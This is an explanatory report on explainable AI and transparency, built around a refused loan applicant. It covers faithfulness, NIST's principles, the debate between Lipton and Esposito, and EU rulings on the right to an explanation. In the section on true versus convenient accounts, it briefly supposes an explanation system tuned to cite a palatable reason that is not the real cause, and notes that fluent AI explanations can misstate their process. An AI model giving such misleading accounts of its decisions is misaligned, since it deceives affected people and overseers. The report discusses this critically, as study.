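# Explainable AI: giving reasons for machine decisions, and why it is hard to match human explanation

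## What does it mean to explain a machine's decision?

Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) try to tell people why a machine decided as it did. In a common example from lending, a woman applies for credit and is refused because the lender's software scored her application below the cut-off. She writes back to ask why. Her question can mean several things, and the lender could answer one of them fully and truthfully without telling her what she wanted to know.

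### The score, and how it becomes a black box

A model, in this field, is a procedure that turns inputs into an output; here it turns facts about an applicant into a score. Each item of input is a feature. Suppose (the case is invented, to keep the arithmetic small) that the lender's model uses three features:

score = 40 + 5 × (income in tens of thousands of dollars) − 12 × (missed payments in the last two years) + 2 × (years at current address)

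The lender grants credit at 50 points or more. The applicant earns $40,000, has missed two payments and has lived at her address for three years, so she scores 40 + 20 − 24 + 6 = 42 and the software turns her down. The fixed numbers in the formula (40, 5, −12 and 2) are the model's parameters. A person could choose them by hand, but in machine learning a training procedure finds them. It scores past borrowers, compares the scores with records of who repaid and who defaulted, and adjusts the parameters step by step until the scores separate the two groups about as well as they can.

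A formula this short is an interpretable model, one that a person can follow without a separate explanation. According to *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the most common interpretable models are decision trees, which are chains of simple questions, and regression models, which are weighted sums like the one above.

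A black-box model is one whose path from input to output people cannot follow. A model can become a black box in two ways, and the first is secrecy. The lender may keep even a four-number formula to itself, as a trade secret or to stop applicants from gaming it. Phillips and colleagues point out that a single explanation may reveal little, but many combined could expose proprietary details. With the formula above, someone could recover every parameter from the scores of four well-chosen test applications.

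A model can also be opaque because it is complex. A neural network, a model made of many layers of simple arithmetic units that feed one another, may have millions of parameters, and printing them all would not help the applicant. Disclosure ends secrecy but doesn't make a model easier to understand, which is one reason for the long dispute over what "transparency" should mean.

### Four answers to "why?"

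The lender could reply by describing how the software works. It multiplies three features by fixed weights, adds the results to a starting value and compares the total with 50. This description is accurate, but it applies equally to every applicant the lender accepted.

Or the lender could name the cause, meaning whatever made this decision come out as it did. Two missed payments took 24 points off her score, and with only one on file she would have scored 54 and got the loan. A cause doesn't have to justify the decision. If a clerk had recorded one of those payments as missed when she had made it on time, that error would have caused the refusal, but nobody would offer it as a reason for refusing her.

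A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of a decision, or that the decider believed did. The lender's managers may have included missed payments in the model because they thought these signalled future trouble, or because they wanted fewer borrowers from certain districts and had noticed that those borrowers missed payments more often. The applicant may well care more about these reasons than about the arithmetic. But she may most want a justification, an account of why refusing her was right. For example, the lender might say that people with two recent missed payments often default, and that a loan they cannot repay leaves them worse off.

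Philosophers of action have long drawn similar distinctions between kinds of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes a government that taxes sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason, one that really favours the tax. But some ministers hold shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, and if they acted because of those shares, that is their motivating reason. The entry illustrates a third kind, the explanatory reason, with Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, but the fact that he falsely believes in it explains the killing, and nothing justifies it. Jonathan Dancy, whom the entry quotes, doubts that these are separate kinds of reason. He thinks people use a single notion of a reason to answer different questions.

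The scheme is hard to apply to machines. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a work on the philosophical foundations of explainable AI, raises the questions of whether explanations of AI should be modelled on motivating or explanatory reasons in humans, and how a system that presumably has no mental states can deal in reasons at all. The credit formula has a mechanism that causes its outputs, but it does not treat any fact as counting in favour of a decision. Any decider's reason behind the refusal belongs to the people who chose the features, the past records and the cut-off. Even they may have no reason to offer for the −12, because the training procedure, not a person, set that number.

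Writers also disagree about how explanation and justification relate. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the decision was reached. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which works from legal practice, treats explanation as part of justification: first come the factors that led to the decision, then the argument that it was right and just. Under the first definition, a lender could justify refusing the applicant with sound reasons that played no part in the refusal. This report therefore keeps the two terms separate and uses "justification" in the first sense.

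Giving a reason also creates a commitment that identifying a cause does not. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, cited in *The Case Against Explainability*, observed that giving a reason for a decision typically means stating a rule or principle broader than the decision itself. A loan officer who tells an applicant "you missed two payments" has more or less committed herself to refusing the next person who missed two, or to saying how his case differs. A complex model's decision creates no such commitment. Missed payments may have caused this refusal, yet the next applicant who missed two may get the loan because of some combination of other features that nobody has noticed.

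All four answers so far could be true while the applicant understands none of them. Besold and Uckelman (2018) argue in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* that reasons and causes hold whether or not anyone grasps them, whereas an explanation involves somebody's knowledge and depends on context. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) similarly argue in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* that a text or diagram is only a candidate explanation. Whether it becomes an explanation depends on what the recipient already knows and believes, what she is trying to do, and her situation. A breakdown of points might explain the refusal to a loan officer but not to the applicant.

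### Explaining a model from outside

When a model is too complex to read, people usually rely on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate process produces after the decision. For example, after a neural network refuses the applicant, a second program could resubmit her file a thousand times with small changes, record which changes move the score, and print "missed payments" in the letter as the reason. Phillips and colleagues note that such a program often needs no knowledge of the network's internals, as long as it can choose the inputs and read the outputs. LIME is a widely used post-hoc method for explaining single decisions.

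Some post-hoc explanations are surrogate models, simple models that people can read and that imitate a complex one. For example, an analyst might collect 10,000 of a neural network's decisions and fit a formula to them that adds up points for three features.

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what determined the output. If a letter gives missed payments as the reason for a refusal, but the network would have refused the applicant even with a spotless record, the letter is unfaithful. Faithfulness doesn't depend on whether the decision was correct, so a lender can give a faithful explanation of a mistaken refusal. A surrogate formula can be unfaithful even if it agrees with the network about nearly every applicant, because it may rely on different features.

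### From recited rules to learned models

Faithfulness was hardly an issue for the first programs that explained their decisions. Stanford researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics. It was an expert system, which meant that its knowledge consisted of if-then rules supplied by specialists. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by the project's members, an early command displayed the rule the program was working on, in the programming language LISP. The team saw that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a physician, so they built a translator.

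*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation with the later version. The program has just asked whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program displays the rule it is applying. Three of the rule's conditions are already established (the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped, and facultative, meaning able to grow with or without oxygen). If the infection also did not come from the hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", 0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. A second WHY brings up the next rule in the chain, which uses the family to identify the organism. The command HOW traces the chain in the opposite direction. When the physician asks how MYCIN established that the organism was gram-negative, the program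 replies that he gave it that information in answer to question 11.

The program produced these replies from a record of each goal it had pursued and each rule it had tried, including whether the rule had succeeded and, if not, why. The physician was therefore reading a translation of the steps the program had actually taken.

Even so, MYCIN's replies left out a good deal, as William Clancey found when he tried to teach medical students with its rules. One rule was that a doctor should not prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* gives the missing reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. MYCIN could recite the rule but had no information about bones or teeth, so it could not have justified the rule. WHY also had a narrow meaning, since it asked only which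 rule the current goal appeared in and what that rule would conclude. A student might want to know why the program considered one kind of meningitis before another, and the true answer was often that somebody had entered the rules in that order, which is a cause but not a medical reason. Clancey reports that physicians, when asked to justify rules they believed and followed, very often could not either, or did so only slowly and tentatively.

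Later builders of expert systems added justifications to the rules that the systems recited. Mueller and colleagues report the claim that this made people more willing to adopt the systems, but also the drawback that a justification can be designed more to persuade the user than to convey the system's knowledge.

Machine learning removed the rules. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that older logical systems could supply a trace of their inferences but coped badly with the complexity of the real world. Learned models performed much better, they write, but built internal representations that people could not read. A WHY command would have nothing to print for a neural network, because none of its millions of parameters is a statement about anything, such as missed payments.

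DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a programme on explainable AI, which it planned in 2015, launched in May 2017 and closed in 2021. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides from the programme's first year, Gunning (2017) listed questions a user would want to ask an AI system, starting with "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?" The list also covers when the system fails and how to correct it. Gunning and Aha write that the agency deliberately chose the word "explainable" over "transparent" or "interpretable" because it wanted effective explanations for human users and was interested in the psychology behind them.

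Eleven teams worked on the technology in three ways. Some altered neural networks so that they learned features people could recognise. Some looked for models with a more readable structure from the start. Others experimented on a finished model from outside and inferred an approximate, explainable surrogate. A twelfth team studied explanation in people. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, Clancey lists his work for that team, which came some forty years after MYCIN.

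The programme also set a standard of evidence. Gunning and Aha held that researchers could not judge an explanation's worth by examining the model, and had to measure how it helped users. The planned evaluation therefore compared people who worked with full explanations, partial explanations, no explanations, and an ordinary system that could not produce them. Research on opaque models was growing anyway as their use spread, but the programme gave the subject its common name and a shared set of questions.

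### NIST's four principles

By 2021 there were many methods for explaining machine decisions but no agreement on what made an explanation good. NIST, the US measurement and standards agency, offered four principles as a starting point. The first, *explanation*, is that a system "delivers or contains accompanying evidence or reason(s) for outputs and/or processes". The second, *meaningful*, is that the intended recipients can understand the explanations. The third, *explanation accuracy*, is that an explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process, which other writers call, roughly, faithfulness. The fourth, *knowledge limits*, is that a system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough of its output. A classifier of bird species should return no species for a photograph of an apple. By the same logic, a credit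 model trained on people with long borrowing records should perhaps return no score for someone who has never borrowed.

The first principle sets no standard of quality, as Phillips and colleagues acknowledge, so a system could satisfy it with an explanation that is both false and unreadable. NIST's usage here is much looser than that of Besold and Uckelman. The second and third principles do set standards, and these can conflict. A detailed account that matches the system's processing may be useless to most of the people who receive it, and a short one that everybody understands may leave out much of what happened. The report gives the example of a neuroscience professor, who explains a finding differently to a colleague than to a student or to her parents. It also describes a case where brevity is better, the US National Weather Service's alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which appropriately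 omits the reason for the warning because people need to reach shelter.

If a network with several hundred features turns down an applicant, she can understand and act on "you missed two payments", but that may be a small part of the truth. NIST does not settle how small a part is acceptable. It allows flexibility in how accuracy is measured, notes that the measures were still under development, and reports that writers in the field disagree about whether an explanation's accuracy or its understandability should weigh more.

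In their 2021 report, Phillips and colleagues said they knew of no system that could hold a two-way conversation about its output and ask the user questions. Chatbots built on language models now do this routinely. That probably makes the second principle easier to meet, but it doesn't help with the third, because an explanation can be fluent, suited to its reader and still wrong about the process that produced the answer.

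## How does explaining a decision differ from making the system transparent?

The lender that refused the applicant could answer her complaint in two ways. It could make the system transparent, meaning open to inspection, by publishing the model's parameters, code and training records, along with a statement of what the model is for. Or it could keep all of that private and explain the decision, by writing to tell her that it refused the loan because she had missed two payments. A lender can do either without the other, although much of the writing on AI uses "transparency" and "explanation" as if they meant the same thing.

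### A passive property and an active one

Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) distinguish transparency from explainability in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): Concepts, Taxonomies, Opportunities and Challenges toward Responsible AI*, a survey of about 400 publications. They define transparency, which they also call interpretability, as a passive characteristic of a model, the degree to which it makes sense to a human observer. Explainability is an active characteristic that covers anything a model does to clarify its internal functions. It also depends on the audience, since they consider an AI system explainable to a particular group if it gives reasons or details that let those people easily understand how it works.

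Explainability is a capacity of the system together with the people who run it, since a model doesn't itself set out to clarify anything. In the lender's case, a clerk or a second program writes the letter. The audience matters even for the simplest models. Arrieta and colleagues count weighted sums like the credit formula as transparent, but add that non-experts may still need a post-hoc explanation, usually a visual one. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, likewise expect that the weights of a linear model will mean nothing to most laypeople until somebody explains them.

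Arrieta and colleagues use "transparent" in a narrow sense, only for models that people can understand as they stand. Others use it more widely to mean disclosure. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey about the data behind language models, classes models as transparent if their developers have released the architecture and parameters, and as "black-boxesque" if the developers restrict access. By that standard, a network with billions of parameters is transparent once its developer releases it, even though nobody can follow how it works. Disclosure can also extend beyond the model. Advocates of "design publicity" want developers to state the goals a system serves and how they built those goals into it. The wider sense is more useful for comparing transparency with explanation, because it separates access to a system from understanding of it.

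### Three things a person might understand

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three levels of transparency by what a person can grasp when looking at a model.

The strictest form of transparency is simulatability, which means that a person can take the inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. Anyone can do this for the credit formula with a pencil. For other models, it depends on whether the person wants to follow one decision or understand the whole model. A decision tree with 20 yes-or-no questions for each applicant takes only 20 steps to classify one of them, but it can have more than a million end points. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but he argues that human cognition is limited enough that no family of models is inherently interpretable. A weighted sum of many thousands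 of features may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

At the level of decomposability, each input, parameter and calculation makes sense by itself. In the credit formula, −12 is the price of a missed payment. A model fails this test if its inputs are anonymous or heavily processed, and Lipton points out that linear models often need heavily processed inputs to perform as well as networks do. Even a readable weight can mislead. In his example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether the other features include signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity. (Presumably people at high risk are also more likely to get vaccinated.)

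Algorithmic transparency concerns the procedure that trained the model. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even with unseen data. Lipton wrote in 2016 that researchers had no such guarantee for deep networks. This knowledge would reassure an engineer who retrains the lender's model every month, but it wouldn't help the applicant.

Later writers kept these labels but changed their meanings. Arrieta and colleagues use "algorithmic transparency" for a user's ability to follow the process from input to output, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses it similarly. Arrieta and colleagues also nest the levels, so that every simulatable model is decomposable too. That doesn't hold under Lipton's definitions, because a person could work out 3 × A − 7 × B by hand without knowing what A and B stand for.

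### Where transparency and explanation come apart

Two of the examples in the table come from Vaassen's *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022). The other two are variations on the lender example.

| Case | Example | What outsiders can inspect | What the person concerned learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent and explained | The lender publishes its three-feature formula and itemises the applicant's score | Every parameter, each with a plain meaning | Two missed payments cost her 24 points and the loan |
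| Transparent but unexplained | The lender uses a large neural network with published weights and sends a bare refusal | Billions of parameters | Only that the answer is no |
| Opaque but explained | Vaassen's hiring committee rejects a candidate and gives a reason | Nothing that went on in the members' brains | He lacks the relevant work experience |
| Opaque and unexplained | Vaassen's GOV-1, an imagined system, selects government staff from a questionnaire | Nothing about how it weighs the answers | Only whether he got the job |

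If a lender publishes the weights of a large network, anyone with the skill and the hardware can run the network on altered copies of a loan application and find out which changes would have led to a loan. Outsiders can then produce explanations that the lender never gave, but the applicant herself usually can't. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) repeats Ananny and Crawford's criticism that the ideal of transparency falsely equates seeing with knowing, and cites findings that too much information makes users worse at spotting a system's errors. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2025, in the Dun & Bradstreet case, that handing over a complex formula does not amount to explaining a credit assessment.

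A machine could replace the committee in the table, since the lender could keep its network secret and still send the applicant a post-hoc explanation.

GOV-1 is a more troubling case because Vaassen removes the usual complaints. He stipulates that the system picks better candidates than any humans or rival software, that rejected applicants can demand a review by other means, and that the public trusts it. He argues that the system is still objectionable because a student who hopes for a government job cannot find out whether to work for higher grades or join an exchange programme. Its opacity therefore takes away some of her power to plan her own life.

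### Esposito's argument

The sociologist Elena Esposito adopts the passive and active distinction and draws a stronger conclusion from it. For her, the important case is the system that is opaque but explained. *Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (Esposito, 2023) begins with an apparent dilemma. If the best-performing models are the hardest to follow, a demand for explanations looks like a demand for worse models. Esposito traces the dilemma to a rarely questioned assumption that nobody can explain an opaque system, and that a system stops being opaque once it is explained.

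Esposito bases her case against the assumption on how people explain themselves. She follows the social theorist Niklas Luhmann, who held that listeners build their own understanding from what a speaker says rather than receiving the speaker's thoughts. People therefore always communicate without access to one another's minds. Sometimes communication fails and the listener asks why. The speaker can't show her his neurons, and they would be no use to her. He says something further, which Luhmann called a reformulation "with the added benefit of better connectivity", meaning roughly that the listener can do more with it. The right reformulation depends on the question, so a rejected candidate and a judge reviewing the same appointment would need different ones. In Esposito's view, the explanation succeeds if the listener understands enough to "respond, object, elaborate".

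Esposito next argues that explaining is a separate process from deciding, and comes after it. She draws on Lipton, who remarked that people have none of his three kinds of transparency and that, for all anyone knows, their ways of deciding and of explaining *may* be distinct, but she states that they are. If people can explain their decisions this way, she reasons, so can machines. A program can reformulate what a network did by a process quite unlike the network's own, so nobody has to simplify the network and lose accuracy. She concludes that explainability does not require transparency, though she accepts that the information the user receives will usually differ from the information the machine used.

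In an earlier paper, *Transparency versus explanation*, Esposito (2021) argues that transparency would not be enough either. She distinguishes the opacity of neural networks, which even experts cannot follow, from a much broader lack of transparency. A readable model may be too large to take in, its training data may be secret, or the person inspecting it may lack the expertise. Even if the law opened every system to inspection, most users would understand no more than before, just as most have never understood the technology they use. But algorithms now make decisions about credit, parole and university places, and Esposito argues that these decisions need explaining, rather than the machinery.

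She also objects to the double standard of asking algorithms to reveal their workings when people accept a plain rationalisation from one another. Vaassen notes that Zerilli and colleagues make the same complaint, while Günther and Kasirzadeh defend the double standard.

### A true account or a convenient one

Suppose the lender's network refused the applicant mainly because of her district, but its developers trained the letter-writing program on customer feedback, and people complain less when a letter mentions missed payments. She receives a clear letter that gives missed payments as the reason. It answers her question and she knows how she might object to it, so it passes Esposito's test. But the explanation is false, and she cannot tell without access to the network.

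Lipton had already called it an open question how anyone could prove an explanation "correct and not merely appeasing". He warned that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people might, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones. He noted that journalists and social scientists had shown that admissions officers and employers who credit "leadership" or "originality" are often disguising racial or gender discrimination. The comparison with people, on which Esposito's argument depends, therefore also gives a reason to distrust explanations. Arrieta and colleagues, her source for the passive and active distinction, associate explainability with an interface that is both comprehensible to humans and an "accurate proxy" of the decision maker, but she does not take up the requirement of accuracy. In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues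 (2023) find explanations without a causal basis to be of "dubious honesty" towards ordinary users, because a company could use them to win trust that its system does not deserve.

Esposito argues that explanations are meant to give people control, and that people can control a thing without knowing everything about it. *Opacity and Complexity of Learning Black Boxes*, her response to commentators, describes learning algorithms as machines that people need not understand but can control as partners in communication. An explanation gives the applicant something to question, verify and contest, and EU data protection law already entitles people to contest certain automated decisions. If the letter cites missed payments, the applicant can send in her bank statements. Esposito concedes that a successful explanation does not guarantee that anyone will put the system's results to good use.

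This answer works when the explanation makes a claim that somebody can check, such as "With one missed payment you would have scored above 50". If the applicant gets a wrongly recorded payment removed and the lender still refuses her, with nothing else changed, she has shown that the letter was wrong. A regulator could test such claims systematically by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in missed payments, or only in district. Vaassen describes a method of this kind, "glass-boxing", in which a tester records how differences in a system's inputs correspond to differences in its outputs, without looking inside. Esposito is therefore right that people can challenge a machine without examining its equivalent of neurons.

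Conversation alone isn't enough to test an explanation, though. Somebody also needs access to the inputs and outputs, which the lender has to grant, and that access is a limited kind of transparency. The explanation also has to be specific enough to fail a test. Lipton set out both requirements: an explanation should rest on falsifiable propositions, and people should have a way to contest these and get the decision changed if they are false. An explanation can make sense to its recipient without meeting either requirement.

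Tests from outside have limits too. They leave out detail that may prove crucial, and they can make a correlation look like a cause, which is part of Cynthia Rudin's case for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions. Vaassen replies that every explanation leaves out detail, and that researchers must establish case by case how reliable these tests are. Most applicants can't run such tests, because they get one decision and have no others to compare it with. Gyevnar and colleagues cite Edwards and Veale's warning about an "illusion of a legal right", where the law tolerates poor automated decisions as long as each comes with some explanation, even one that nobody could use to overturn the outcome.

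### What else "transparency" can mean

Researchers do not yet use these terms consistently. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) distinguishes them much as above, defining transparency as openness about how developers design, train and deploy a system, and explainability as rationales fitted to each kind of recipient. But *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) carries a note added after publication because it had misreported Lipton's scheme. Lipton uses interpretability as the overarching term and divides it into transparency and post-hoc explanation.

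Others use transparency as the umbrella term. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, treat explainability as one narrow, "model-close" strand of it. The other issues they include are trade secrets, the risk that people will game a system whose workings they can see, users' understanding of data and algorithms, the obscure trade in consumer data, and the difficulty supervisors have in detecting discrimination when results are personalised. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) similarly makes interpretability and explainability two components of transparency. This usage suits lawyers because, according to Gyevnar and colleagues, EU law treats transparency as a means to other ends, such as accountability, while explainable AI tends to pursue it as an end in itself.

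If transparency is used as an umbrella term, a lender with a duty to be transparent would have to do more than write a good refusal letter. It would also have to explain, for example, where it bought its data. But this usage is vague. Mei and colleagues collected seven definitions of transparency, ranging from comprehensible privacy policies to enough detail for other researchers to reproduce a system's performance, and they observe that people who use the word often talk past each other. A lender could therefore call itself transparent after meeting only the least demanding definition.

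Vaassen instead defines transparency through explanation. On his account, a system is transparent to a person to the extent that she is in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. One thing causally explains another if changing the first, while holding the other causes fixed, is accompanied by a change in the second or its probability. Grasping the explanation means knowing the causes and how the outcome varies with them. She doesn't need to know the mechanism, just as she can understand what a volume control does without understanding the electronics.

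Vaassen's definition reverses the classification of two of the four cases. The network with published weights is opaque to the applicant, because she can't tell from the weights what would have changed the result. The hiring committee is partly transparent to the candidate, if his inexperience really was the cause. A false letter makes nothing transparent, however satisfying it is. The definition therefore requires accuracy, which Esposito's test does not, but it doesn't tell the applicant how to detect a false letter. A true explanation can also fall short if the applicant can't use it. In one of Vaassen's examples, the explanation is that an application activated node 64879508, which activated a second node and inhibited a third, and that this pattern led to the rejection.

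A regulator that adopted Vaassen's definition would have little reason to demand source code for the applicant's sake. It would ask the lender which changes reliably alter the outcome, and would want people to know this before they apply, while they can still act on it. It could let the lender leave out incidental patterns in the model, such as a Twitter handle without numerals improving one narrow group's chances by 0.02 percent. But it would probably want the lender to list more than one way to get a loan, since one applicant may find it easier to earn more and another to move house.

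Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, also treat transparency as relative to people, but specifically to their roles, such as candidate, recruiter or auditor. A system is transparent to a role to the degree that its structure can settle the questions people in that role legitimately ask. Brännström and colleagues set aside the separate question of whether those people would understand the answers. They argue that answerability has to come before explanation, because a truthful explanation is possible only if the system contains the answer. They tried the approach on an AI recruitment tool before a municipality integrated the tool into its hiring. "Why was the candidate rejected?" is a question about the whole hiring process, including the criteria and the competition, so a vendor could publish everything about its model and still leave the question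 unanswerable. An organisation that followed this approach would check, before installing such a tool, whether the hiring process and the tool together will keep the information a rejected candidate is entitled to ask for.

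## What must a person be told about an automated decision?

A rejected applicant's rights depend on where she lives and how the lender reached its decision. In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs to for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

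Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions, a phrase that could mean anything from one sentence to the source code. The GDPR mentions an explanation of an individual decision only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and creates no duty by itself. Lawyers argued for years about whether people had a right to such an explanation, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the question in February 2025.

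### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The dispute behind the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused to enter into or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman the judgment calls CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to tell her about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order, arguing that a trade secret protected its method and that it had already told her enough by saying it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court found that she could not understand from this how the agency had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, but the agency sent her nothing more. The City of Vienna,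 which was responsible for enforcement, declined to act because it thought the agency had met its duty, so CK sued the city.

The Administrative Court in Vienna now had to decide what the agency should actually hand over, and it appointed an expert. The expert's minimum list had four items:

- the personal data that the agency had processed to form each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
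- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the agency had assigned to CK for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

For the lender's three-feature model, this would mean telling the applicant the income, missed payments and years at her address that the lender had on file, the formula, and the 20, −24 and 6 points she received. The intervals would matter if the lender scored income in bands, giving everyone between $35,000 and $45,000 the same 20 points. She could see from them that a raise of $4,000 would not have helped her.

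The expert also wanted the agency to give CK a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers, so that she could verify the other information she received.

There was good reason to check the information the agency had sent CK. It included a score and showed that she had very good credit standing, yet the profiling behind the refusal had found her unable to pay €10 a month. The judgment does not establish why the two results differed. The Vienna court observed that the right would be useless if people could not verify such information, since any company could give a false answer. In 2022 it referred the matter to the Court of Justice.

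### What the Court accepts as an explanation

The credit agency had the duty to explain, although the phone operator had turned CK away. This follows from the SCHUFA case of December 2023, in which the Court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score relies heavily on it.

In CK's case the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation, both of how the mechanism works and of the result in their case. The court reasoned that the purpose of this right is to help people contest automated decisions, which they are entitled to do but cannot do properly without understanding what led to the decision. The company must therefore explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data.

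In paragraph 59 of the judgment, the Court holds that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. This conflicts with the expert's list, which included the formula as one of its four items. But the Court objected only to the "mere" communication of a "complex" formula, so a lender with a three-feature model could probably still include the formula along with a brief explanation of what it means. A company need not disclose its full algorithm, but it must give an explanation even if its system is complex, and the person must at least be able to understand which of her data the system used.

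For credit scoring, paragraph 62 lets a national court accept a simpler explanation as sufficient, in which the company tells the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Software can search for one even in a model that nobody can read. The refused loan applicant could receive several. She would have reached 50 points with one fewer missed payment, with $16,000 more income, or after four more years at her address. All three are true, but the first might lead her to check the lender's records and the second to look for a better job. The Court does not say how a company should choose among them. Its wording is also permissive, so a national court could ask for more.

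### Who checks the answer?

The Vienna court had asked whether CK must be able to find out if the explanation was accurate. The Court of Justice did not say that she always must. It pointed out that another part of Article 15 already lets her see her personal data and check that they are correct, and that this access includes the profile on which the operator acted, if the agency had never given it to her. The agency also had to explain how it had actually arrived at the profiling result.

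The word "actually" in the holding makes faithfulness a legal requirement, so a clear and friendly account of some other calculation would not comply. But the Court did not require anything like the expert's list of other people's scores, so unless a national court gives CK a way to check, she cannot be sure of detecting an unfaithful explanation herself.

The agency also relied on trade secrecy as a defence, and Austrian law, as a rule, excluded access wherever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not permit such a blanket exclusion, because a regulator or court has to weigh the interests case by case. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed material to the regulator or court, which decides how much of it the person may see.

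The Vienna court had proposed also using this kind of closed procedure to check whether the company had told the person the truth. The authority would compare the secret material with what the company had told her. The Court of Justice's answer mentions only balancing interests to decide the extent of her access. Still, a regulator that has the real formula is well placed to notice if the company's letter describes a different one. This may be the most practical check that the judgment makes available, although CK would have to trust a comparison she could not see.

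### The Uber fine

A company can also break the GDPR in ways that explaining its decisions would not fix. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for its treatment of drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, 171 French drivers had complained about incidents from 2018 to 2022, and the Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. The authority made two separate findings.

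One concerns the decisions themselves, under Article 22. Uber's systems deactivated drivers' accounts with no human involvement, and drivers could not earn through the platform while deactivated. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, says the deactivations were temporary when the system suspected fraud, and temporary or permanent when customers gave low ratings. Toby Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives examples of the suspected fraud, such as needless detours to inflate the fare.

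The authority also found that Uber did not sufficiently inform drivers about its automated decision-making. The European Data Protection Board lists this under Article 13, which obliges a company to inform people when it collects their data, before it has decided anything about them. The fault therefore seems to be a lack of general information, not a failure to tell each driver why he was deactivated. The authority did not divide the fine between the two findings (PPC Land, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026), so nobody can tell how much of it is for the lack of information. Uber had already received a €10 million fine in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers.

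Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The company disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. According to Sterling, Uber says that it never automated permanent deactivations and that 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

In the regulator's view, Uber would have broken Article 22 even if it had sent every driver an accurate account of the detours its system had flagged, because no human looked at the case before the software acted. But human review can weaken the right to an explanation. A decision is no longer solely automated once a person with real authority to overrule the software makes it. The duty to give meaningful information about the logic applies "at least" to solely automated decisions, and it is unclear how far it extends beyond them. A lender might therefore owe an applicant less of an explanation after hiring someone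 to review its scores, though the reviewer would have to do more than approve the scores. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority insisted in draft guidance from 2025 that human assessors must be able to overrule an algorithm and must do so when warranted.

The same authority published draft guidelines on the right to an explanation in April 2026. They cover the content, timing and presentation of explanations, according to a law firm's summary, Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). The authority planned to issue the final version later that year, according to its notice for a CPDP conference workshop, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*. The law itself could still change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which companies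 may automate decisions.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems according to the risk in how people use them, closes part of the gap that human review opens. Its Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of output from a high-risk system, so it can apply even where a loan officer makes the final choice. The systems in question appear in a list, Annex III, which includes software that assesses people's creditworthiness and software that recruits, evaluates or dismisses workers. (Article 86 leaves out one category on the list, critical infrastructure.)

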